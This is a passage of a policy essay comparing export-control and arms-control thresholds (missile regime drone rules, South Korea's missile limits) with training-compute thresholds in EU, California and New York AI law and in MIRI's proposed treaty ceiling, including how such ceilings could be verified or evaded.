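Vann Van Diepen, a former American nonproliferation official, had raised a different objection in 2018. He warned that if members relaxed the rules for drones because armies now used them for ordinary warfare, someone could later make the same argument for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles.

### From slow drones to all drones

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and then loosened the rules for missiles as well. White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) presents a memorandum of 3 January 2025 as a way to strengthen close allies, including Australia and Britain under the AUKUS defence pact. Van Diepen, in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, lists what changed:

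- The "rare occasions" for exporting Category I missiles, drones and space launchers could now include sales to certain partners with strong export controls. This apparently ended a traditional American ban on all such exports to countries outside the regime.
- The United States could help certain members' own missile programmes. Since 1993 it had generally helped only the British and French ones.
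- It could support space launchers in some countries outside the regime.

The memorandum kept the presumption of denial and the absolute ban on exporting missile factories. Van Diepen worried most about space launchers. The United States had always treated them as interchangeable with ballistic missiles, and had opposed the Iranian and North Korean launch programmes for that reason. Helping some non-members build launchers while refusing to help them build missiles would weaken its argument. Russia or China could also use the same "national discretion" to help their friends.

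On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio approved the reinterpretation. The five-year-old speed limit of 800 kilometres per hour no longer affected how an export was reviewed. An American official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (quoted in Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers that Saudi Arabia had requested that spring. The department said that the regime remained an important part of American policy and that each sale would still go through its ordinary arms transfer review, which considers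 proliferation.

The department's policy covers drones but apparently not missiles, so applying it requires telling the two apart. A drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target could reasonably count as either, and the regime's members never adopted the definition of a cruise missile that the United States proposed in 2018.

CSIS welcomed the change and wanted much more. Its paper argues that missiles have become ordinary weapons and that the United States should presume in favour of selling them to close allies. The paper supports a bill in Congress that would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and other close partners. Van Diepen's 2018 warning therefore fairly described how the argument would develop, though people who think allies need more missiles would see no harm in that development.

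Supporters also say that American restraint created competitors. The Washington Institute (2025) argues that China, Turkey and others filled the gap the United States left when it refused to sell its most advanced drones to many partners. CSIS blames the regime for the absence of American drones in Ukraine, which was flying Turkish Bayraktars when Russia invaded in February 2022. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, and a drone with so small a payload falls in Category II, where the United States could have approved a sale without overcoming a presumption of denial. That supports Stohl's point about smaller drones. However, the Saudi request for Reapers shows that some buyers want large ones, and the Congressional Research Service reports that China, which is not a member of the regime, is said to have exported drones above the threshold.

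The effect of the American changes is also uncertain. CSIS complains that the 2020 policy introduced new delays and conditions, and says it is unclear whether officials ever meaningfully applied the January 2025 memorandum.

### The numbers that survived in 2026

The old numbers remained in use at the US Commerce Department, which licenses civil drones and some military ones. *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a rule of 20 January that allowed exporters to send two groups of drones to close allies without an individual licence, under certain conditions. One group can fly 300 kilometres but carries less than the Category I payload. The other has spraying equipment that holds more than 20 litres, a limit more directly related to the danger of chemical and biological attack than speed is. Drones able to carry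 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres did not qualify.

A further rule on 13 August relaxed controls on many commercial drones that can fly for less than three hours, up from a previous limit of 30 minutes. But Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* (2026) reports that missile controls still applied to any drone with a range of 300 kilometres, whatever its payload, as Item 19 had required since 1993. The United States thus kept the regime's numbers for the drones that Commerce licenses, although the State Department had already dropped the presumption attached to those numbers for the military drones under its authority.

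China has set its own thresholds. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that new rules, due to take effect on 18 November 2026, require authorisation to export long-endurance drones and those with large spraying systems. China's commerce ministry said it was tightening control of higher-risk items and easing trade in drones that civilians now commonly use. The two governments reached the same three-hour figure within about two months, without any amendment to the regime's list.

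### South Korea's missile limits

The United States could reinterpret the drone rule on its own, but the limits on South Korea's missiles were an agreement between two governments, so each change had to be negotiated. These limits were also a quantitative cap in the strict sense, because they restricted what South Korea could develop for itself. The United States accepted no matching limit on its own missiles.

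| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | American alarm at South Korea's 1978 missile test |
| 1997 or 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | To bring South Korea into the regime |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | To reach all of North Korea |
| 2017 | 800 km | None | North Korea's nuclear and missile tests |
| 2021 | None | None | South Korea's missiles had outgrown the limits |

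Under the 1979 limit, a South Korean missile stationed near the border could reach Pyongyang but not the far north.

South Korea's limit rose to 300 kilometres in 1997 according to CSIS, or in 2001, the year it joined the regime, according to the Arms Control Association and Spector. The new limit matched the regime's threshold. In an account that CSIS reproduces, Speier says a Pentagon working group based that figure on the Korean theatre in 1983, the most compact theatre it was considering. The figure allowed for missiles placed well back from the border and aimed at targets well beyond it.

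The same account explains why South Korea was not satisfied with 300 kilometres for long. That was roughly the shortest range that would interest a military planner there, and North Korea is much longer than that from south to north. In October 2012 the United States agreed to a range of 800 kilometres, enough to hit any part of North Korea. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* describes this range as beyond the regime's guidelines, but the guidelines govern only exports. South Korea tested a 500-kilometre missile in June 2015 and announced that October that it would deploy 800-kilometre missiles in 2017.

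After North Korea's sixth nuclear test, in September 2017, the two governments removed the payload limit and kept the range limit. This also weakened the range limit, because a missile built for a heavy warhead can fly farther with a lighter one. A hypothetical missile with 6,500 kilograms of fuel and 1,500 kilograms of structure that carries 2,000 kilograms over 800 kilometres would carry a 500-kilogram warhead about 1,500 kilometres, by the rough rule that range grows with the square of a rocket's final speed. This missile would have far exceeded the 2012 limit, but it would have been legal under the 2017 one as long as South Korea paired the full 800-kilometre range with the 2,000-kilogram warhead.

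The two governments ended the limits in 2021. CSIS says this final step reflected what South Korea could already build, and that each earlier increase was a practical response to the demand for longer-range missiles. The agreement had no equivalent of the London naval treaty's escalator clause, which let a party exceed its limits when an outsider's construction threatened it. South Korea had to persuade Washington each time it wanted a higher limit, while North Korea, which had accepted no limits, kept building.

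## Compute thresholds already written into AI law

The limits on South Korea's missiles forbade it to develop any missile that exceeded them, whereas no threshold in the AI laws described here bans development. A developer that passes a compute threshold in Europe, California or New York may finish training the model and sell it, but takes on duties to report, test or publish.

| Law | Training compute | Duties above the number | Start |
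|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All of these, plus notifying regulators, evaluating the model, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | A public report on each model and reports of serious incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
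| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement from large companies | 1 January 2027 |

The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the AI Act itself. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. The figure is roughly the amount of training compute above which a model that generates language, images or video counts as "general-purpose". A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not count, because it generates none of these.

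The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, often before training starts. It can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, using test scores as evidence. Safeguards do not count in this argument, and the developer's duties apply while the Commission decides.

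New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to a prohibition. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement mostly covers names, owners and contacts, and the section requiring it lists no grounds for refusing one. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

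Two earlier American rules also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above that level, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. A Commerce Department rule issued that same month required licences to export the parameters of unreleased models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set new limits on chip exports. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

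Congress has not replaced either rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three pending bills that would let the government block dangerous models, one of them by requiring approval before release.

### How the law counts operations

The developer does the counting. The Commission accepts two methods. The first starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U the share of that speed the chips actually reach. The Commission's own example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, at 50 per cent. On those figures, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

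The second method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction.

Either estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent, as long as the developer believes it is within that margin and records its assumptions. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The margin is wider than the 19 per cent by which the battleship Bismarck exceeded its declared tonnage. This is tolerable for a rule that only triggers duties, because a company just over the threshold has avoided some testing and paperwork but has built nothing illegal.

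The laws differ in what they include:

| Compute used for | EU, at the 10^25 threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counted, even for data the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not counted | Not mentioned |
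| Training the "parent" model in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The American entries follow the wording of New York's act and the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which define the quantity of compute in a single sentence. That sentence covers the original training run and any later "material modifications", but gives no method of calculation or margin of error.

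### When another company modifies the model

Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and lets anyone download it, and an unrelated company B trains it further on its own data. Under the Commission's guidelines, B normally becomes the legal provider of the new version only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If B does not know A's figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

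| Compute that B adds | B knows A's figure | B cannot know it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | No new duties | No new duties |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | No new duties | B is the provider |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | B is the provider | B is the provider |

When B becomes the provider, it must notify the Commission and take on the duties for the most advanced models. In the middle row, B has used more compute than would bring a new model under those duties, but they don't apply to B if it knows A's compute figure. If A had done the same extra training, it would have counted as part of A's model, and A's existing duties would have covered it.

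The European Commission chose a relative limit because a larger model needs more compute to learn the same extra data. It expects few companies to reach the limit for now, and its *General FAQ* states that most fine-tuning falls below it.

The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just under the main threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If developer A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and developer B modifies it using another 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. On a literal reading, neither has to notify anyone, because A never reached 10^25 and B used less than a third of A's compute. The Commission can still designate a model on its own initiative, and it calls the one-third rule indicative.

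California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no fixed threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person "has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude a small firm that adapts another developer's model, though under the law's clause on modifications, the original training run also counts.

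### Comparison with standard displacement

The naval treaties left fuel and reserve feed water out of a ship's tonnage, and designers classified as much weight as they could as one or the other. The EU's count of training compute has omissions that could have a similar effect, and the largest is distillation.

Suppose a laboratory has a parent model with 500 billion parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP. The parent writes two trillion tokens of text, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP at about two operations per parameter per token. The laboratory then uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a 50-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including that text. The smaller model's legal total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, although much of its ability may come from a parent trained with ten times the threshold. If the laboratory published the synthetic text, the legal total would fall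 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Few laboratories would give competitors such text just to avoid some reporting, but a ban above the threshold would give them a stronger reason to do so.

Leaving fuel out of a ship's counted weight did not let a navy build a stronger ship within the limit, because fuel cannot serve as a gun. The parent model's compute, however, does contribute to the smaller model's capability. A closer naval equivalent would have been a rule that let a shipyard fit armour from an old battleship to a new one without counting the armour's weight.

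New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million distilling them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The 2026 amendment removed that clause to bring the law closer to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

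AI developers have less reason to exploit omissions in these laws' counting rules than naval designers, who faced a limit on each ship, because exceeding a compute threshold only brings added burdens. A ceiling that used the same counting rules would have the same omissions.

### How the thresholds have aged

In December 2024, the European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that only a handful of companies were developing models in the most advanced class. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The earliest was GPT-4, released in March 2023.

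Passing 10^25 operations is no longer expensive by the industry's standards. Under the Commission's assumptions, it takes about 5.6 million H100 chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that is about $11 million for the successful run, excluding staff and failed attempts. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would cost about $112 million.

Some models below the European threshold have been close to the best of their time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. Applying the Commission's second formula to the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1, built from V3 a month later, rivalled OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. The legal total would be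 higher because it includes post-training and synthetic data, but these would have to triple the figure to reach 10^25.

The European threshold therefore now covers models well behind the leading ones, and it may have missed at least one that was near them.

### Who can change the numbers

The naval powers could raise a limit only by agreement or through an escalator clause, and the missile regime can amend its list only by consensus. The AI thresholds are much easier to change, because a single jurisdiction sets each one.

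The Commission can amend the European threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25. The Commission has changed the lower threshold, which required changing only its own guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the consultation draft suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the final figure to 10^23 because it decided that several of its small reference models were research projects and did not represent the companies the Act was meant to cover.

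California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make those changes. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the act and recommend amendments, but the 10^26 figure is set in the statute.

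Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its aim. A threshold meant to cover the leading developers should rise as they use more compute. One meant to catch models that could help someone build a biological weapon should fall, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The AI Act and SB 53 both follow the frontier. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, and California's department must keep its definition aimed at models "at the frontier". A model as capable as today's leaders could therefore eventually fall outside the strictest rules, even though it would be no safer.

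### Company revenue as a second test

California applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York now uses the same test. Its original act classified developers by their spending on compute, and counted a model as frontier only if its compute cost more than $100 million.

Unlike a revenue test, a cost test of that kind weakens as chips become cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, a run slightly above 10^26 operations costs about $112 million and meets the threshold. At $1.50, it costs about $84 million, and the same model is not covered.

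SB 53's drafters wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they acknowledged that such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But a company's revenue reflects what it can afford and has little to do with what its model can do. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would be exempt from publishing a safety framework, although it would still have to report serious incidents. High revenue alone also does not bring a company under the law. A company with $100 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train.

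Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed a remedy for the first of these gaps. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill based on a framework that would cover developers of very large models with either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no customers.

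### Is compute a good trigger?

The Commission says it relies on compute because it does not think it can list every ability that makes a model general-purpose or dangerous, and because compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one figure that the developer can calculate. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy and may use test scores in future. For the most advanced class of models, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act already lets it consider criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the types of input and output.

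The laws handle harmless models above the threshold better than dangerous models below it. In Europe, the developer of a weak model can contest the presumption. A dangerous model below 10^25 comes under the strictest duties only if somebody notices it and the Commission designates it. California has no equivalent power to designate models. Its law also covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes a specialised biology model however much compute it uses. Biden's 10^23 threshold for biological models covered some such models until Trump revoked it.

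Compute still seems a better trigger than test results for a reporting rule, because a false alarm does little harm and test results may come only after the company is using the model internally. The case for compute would be weaker if exceeding the EU's compute threshold were the only way for a model to come under the law, since DeepSeek's V3 suggests that a competent developer can build a capable model without reaching it.

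## Proposals for a treaty ceiling on AI training compute

The AI laws now in force set no ceiling on training compute. The most detailed plan for one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles under which no state could allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP.

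They propose the ceiling because they think AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. They want to stop progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. Readers who think the danger is smaller will find the ceiling far too low, but a higher one would face most of the same technical problems.

### Miotti's global cap

The idea of a worldwide ceiling goes back to 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommended a global compute cap, an internationally governed AI consortium, and a rule that companies must show in advance that a powerful model is safe. A month later Andrea Miotti, who worked for the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, published a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Under the draft, developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to follow safety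 rules such as outside audits and risk assessments, and states would prohibit both civilian and military systems above 10^24 FLOP.

Miotti's prohibition covered possession and use as well as development. GPT-4 was already on the market, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the limit. Taken literally, the draft would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.

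Miotti also defined a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and he gave no rule for converting them. The MIRI draft converts every operation to its 16-bit equivalent and uses either that total or the plain number of operations, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

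### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved techniques only |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The third row deals mainly with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a treaty could not take them back, but it could stop people from improving them with large amounts of further training.

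A new technical body could authorise exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. It would answer to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A pause by both countries would hold for only a couple of years unless they enforced it in other countries.

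Other states would have a reason to join because members would keep access to AI chips, while exports to outsiders would face a presumption of denial, like the one the missile regime applies to large missiles. If sanctions failed to stop a state from building superintelligence, the draft would allow members to sabotage or bomb its computing facilities. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign such a treaty.

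The draft's commentary describes runs between 10^22 and 10^24 as needing a report but no approval, whereas the article itself requires approval. The limit on further training applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs, so eleven runs of just under 10^22 each would pass 10^23 in total without any of them needing a report.

### Why the ceiling is closer to scrapping than to a freeze

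A freeze would let developers keep training models as large as today's, while a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would force them to train smaller ones. That ceiling is a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute and a tenth of the European Union's reporting threshold. A company whose largest run used 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its next one by 99 per cent.

Even some cheaper models would exceed the ceiling. In the version published in 2026, Scher and colleagues give training compute of about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. Another precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty that required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each.

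Unlike those treaties, the MIRI draft would leave existing systems in service. Companies could keep selling access to GPT-4 and its successors but could not train replacements on the same scale. In that respect it resembles the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which left proven large warheads in the arsenals and stopped full-yield tests of new ones.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose 10^24 because they think models trained with less compute are safe under 2025 methods, and it leaves some margin for better methods. They call their numbers guesses. When it released the draft, the MIRI Technical Governance Team promised follow-up posts on the choice of thresholds and on ways around the rules. The published version leaves out a full discussion of the thresholds, so it only briefly justifies the number on which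 the rest of the treaty depends.

### Sixteen chips for two years

A ceiling on training runs is hard to enforce if anyone can own enough chips to break it unnoticed. The draft therefore requires states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and house it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes them as roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has.

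At the H100's peak of 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16. To reach the ceiling they would need

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or two years. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips reach only half their peak speed but work on 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast, so the answer is still two years. With 16-bit numbers at half speed it would be four.

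| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The targets in the last column closely follow the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24, so authorities would find most clusters at about the time an illegal run could have finished. The largest clusters are the exception, since they could finish one within hours. The treaty text sets a stricter deadline of 120 days for everything above 16 chips, which seems optimistic if the smallest clusters are expected to take two years to find.

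The 16-chip limit protects the 10^24 ceiling much better than it protects the 10^23 limit on further training. A laboratory with 16 unregistered chips could download a powerful model and exceed the 10^23 limit after about ten weeks of further training.

### Checking compliance step by step

1. Count the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors in them, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered building. For older chips, governments would require owners to report them and would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Each state would update its register every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead.

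2. Watch power and buildings. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can pick out the substations, power lines and waste heat of a large site. Inspectors could also visit places with a good excuse for heavy consumption, such as aluminium smelters. This method fails for small clusters, because 16 chips use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a powerful electric shower.

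3. Find out what the chips are doing. Training a large model makes many chips work on the same parameters, and they must constantly exchange corrections over very fast links. Answering users' questions needs much less communication. Inspectors could therefore restrict the speed of the links so that a data centre could run old models but not train big new ones. They could also install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

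4. Inspect suspicious places. After credible information about a violation, from a satellite or a whistleblower for example, the Executive Council could order an inspection. The state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The first step has to deal with chips that have already disappeared. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Just 1,000 of them in one hidden building could reach the ceiling in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find clusters of about 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

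The third step depends on how developers train models today. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, requires generating many answers, so part of it looks like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues would like chips that can report securely on their own work, but they think these need two to five more years of development, and inspectors would have to be on site until then.

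The voting rule weakens the fourth step. Any inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first means both the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and secret projects in these two countries would matter most. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by offering whistleblowers asylum.

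### Runs split across sites

A developer could also spread a run over many clusters that are each too small to require registration. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would have 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million. If the connections between sites did not slow training, the chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over a week. In practice the run would take longer, perhaps much longer, because ordinary internet links carry far less data than the cables inside a data centre.

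The draft forbids this in two ways. It counts chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task, wherever they are, and it bans research on training methods that would work across scattered sites. But the first rule helps only if somebody notices that the chips are working together. States would have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, but would not have to register every small purchase. Daley distinguishes this problem from that of a hidden data centre, because inspectors might see every site and still not know that the work there belongs to one run, or which company or country should be held responsible for it.

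### What the inspectors would learn

Daley argued in August 2026 that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because inspectors who check a training run also learn things unrelated to compliance. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a foreign monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

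Restricting inspectors to a narrow set of facts may not prevent spying. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring data. The other side could also store the reports and analyse them years later with more powerful AI. Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying releases less data, which makes its rival less sure that the government is complying. The rival then demands more access, and the fear of spying grows.

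Daley proposes that the two sides design and test monitoring that reveals whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have tried such methods on six limited tasks, but he says nobody has shown that they would work against a determined government.

The MIRI draft, by contrast, would require developers of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to show inspectors all their code and training data, although inspectors could not take copies away. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments without filtering it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak secrets. They would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though other members might regard this as unfair.

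The code for permitted runs would probably be less valuable under a ceiling than under the declaration agreement Daley has in mind, because inspectors would allow only approved techniques on a modest scale. Data centres used for intelligence or military work would remain just as sensitive, and the rules would cover any with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

### How a fixed ceiling weakens

A compute ceiling weakens as algorithmic efficiency rises. If efficiency improves by a factor g every year, then after t years a ceiling of L allows what would have needed

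L × g^t

with the methods available when the treaty began. To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to L ÷ g^t.

Estimates of g differ widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho. Ho's later work with Denain and others estimated about 6, and 16 is well inside its plausible range.

| Yearly gain | Gain after three years | What 10^24 FLOP then achieves, in FLOP at the original efficiency | Ceiling needed to stand still |
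|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6× | 216× | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 16× | 4,096× | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^20 |

Suppose the most capable model when the treaty starts took 10^26 FLOP to train, 100 times the ceiling. Developers could legally match it after 4.2 years if training efficiency triples each year, after 2.6 years if it grows sixfold and after 1.7 years if it grows sixteenfold. To offset these gains, the parties would have to lower the ceiling by about 9 per cent a month at the slowest rate and 21 per cent at the fastest.

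Improving algorithms would weaken a fixed ceiling even before states sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues judged a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP safe with the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a treaty signed a year later would need a ceiling of about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to give the same protection.

These rates may overstate what would happen under a treaty. They come from a period when companies had more chips each year to test ideas on, and a ceiling would prevent most large experiments. But progress can come in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, the 2024 paper estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. A jump like that could arrive with little warning, and a yearly adjustment would come too late.

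### Compute spent when people use a model

Lowering the ceiling would not limit the compute that developers use after training, because the draft counts only computation that changes a model's parameters. Reasoning models perform better when they use more compute on each answer.

On the assumptions in the chip table, a registered data centre with 100,000 H100s performs 10^24 operations every 2.8 hours. If it only ran existing models, it would legally use more than 3,000 times the training ceiling in a year. Most of this compute would go on ordinary requests, but the owner could use a large share for a few difficult problems.

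It could also use a model trained before the treaty to write training text for a new one below the ceiling. The European rules count the compute used to generate such text if the developer keeps the text private, but the draft's definition of a training run leaves that compute out. Inspectors would see the data if the new run exceeded 10^22, and the technical body could leave the method off its approved list, but nobody would check a run below 10^22.

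Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness and mention OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign of it. They propose starting soon. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that using existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. If stronger models came before a treaty, governments would have to monitor what people ask AI systems to do, which would be more intrusive than checking whether chips are training. Companies have since released stronger models, which weakens the case for leaving use alone.

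The technical body could partly respond by testing old models for abilities that new prompting methods bring out. The tests would measure how much the permitted models had gained, but the body could not use the training ceiling to reverse the gain.

### Restricting research

To slow the erosion, the draft would ban or control research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and entirely different approaches to AI. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The Washington treaty, by contrast, did not restrict design work, and Japan planned the battleship Yamato before the treaty's limits expired.

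Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that do similar work. Scher and colleagues also suggest incentives like those offered after the Cold War, when an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs to keep them from selling their knowledge.

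Even a ban that only cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold would matter, because the ceiling would weaken by a factor of 3.4 in three years instead of 27. But the research that is hardest to detect may also be the most dangerous to the treaty. A FLOP limit would not restrict a new approach to AI that needed little compute, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop one.

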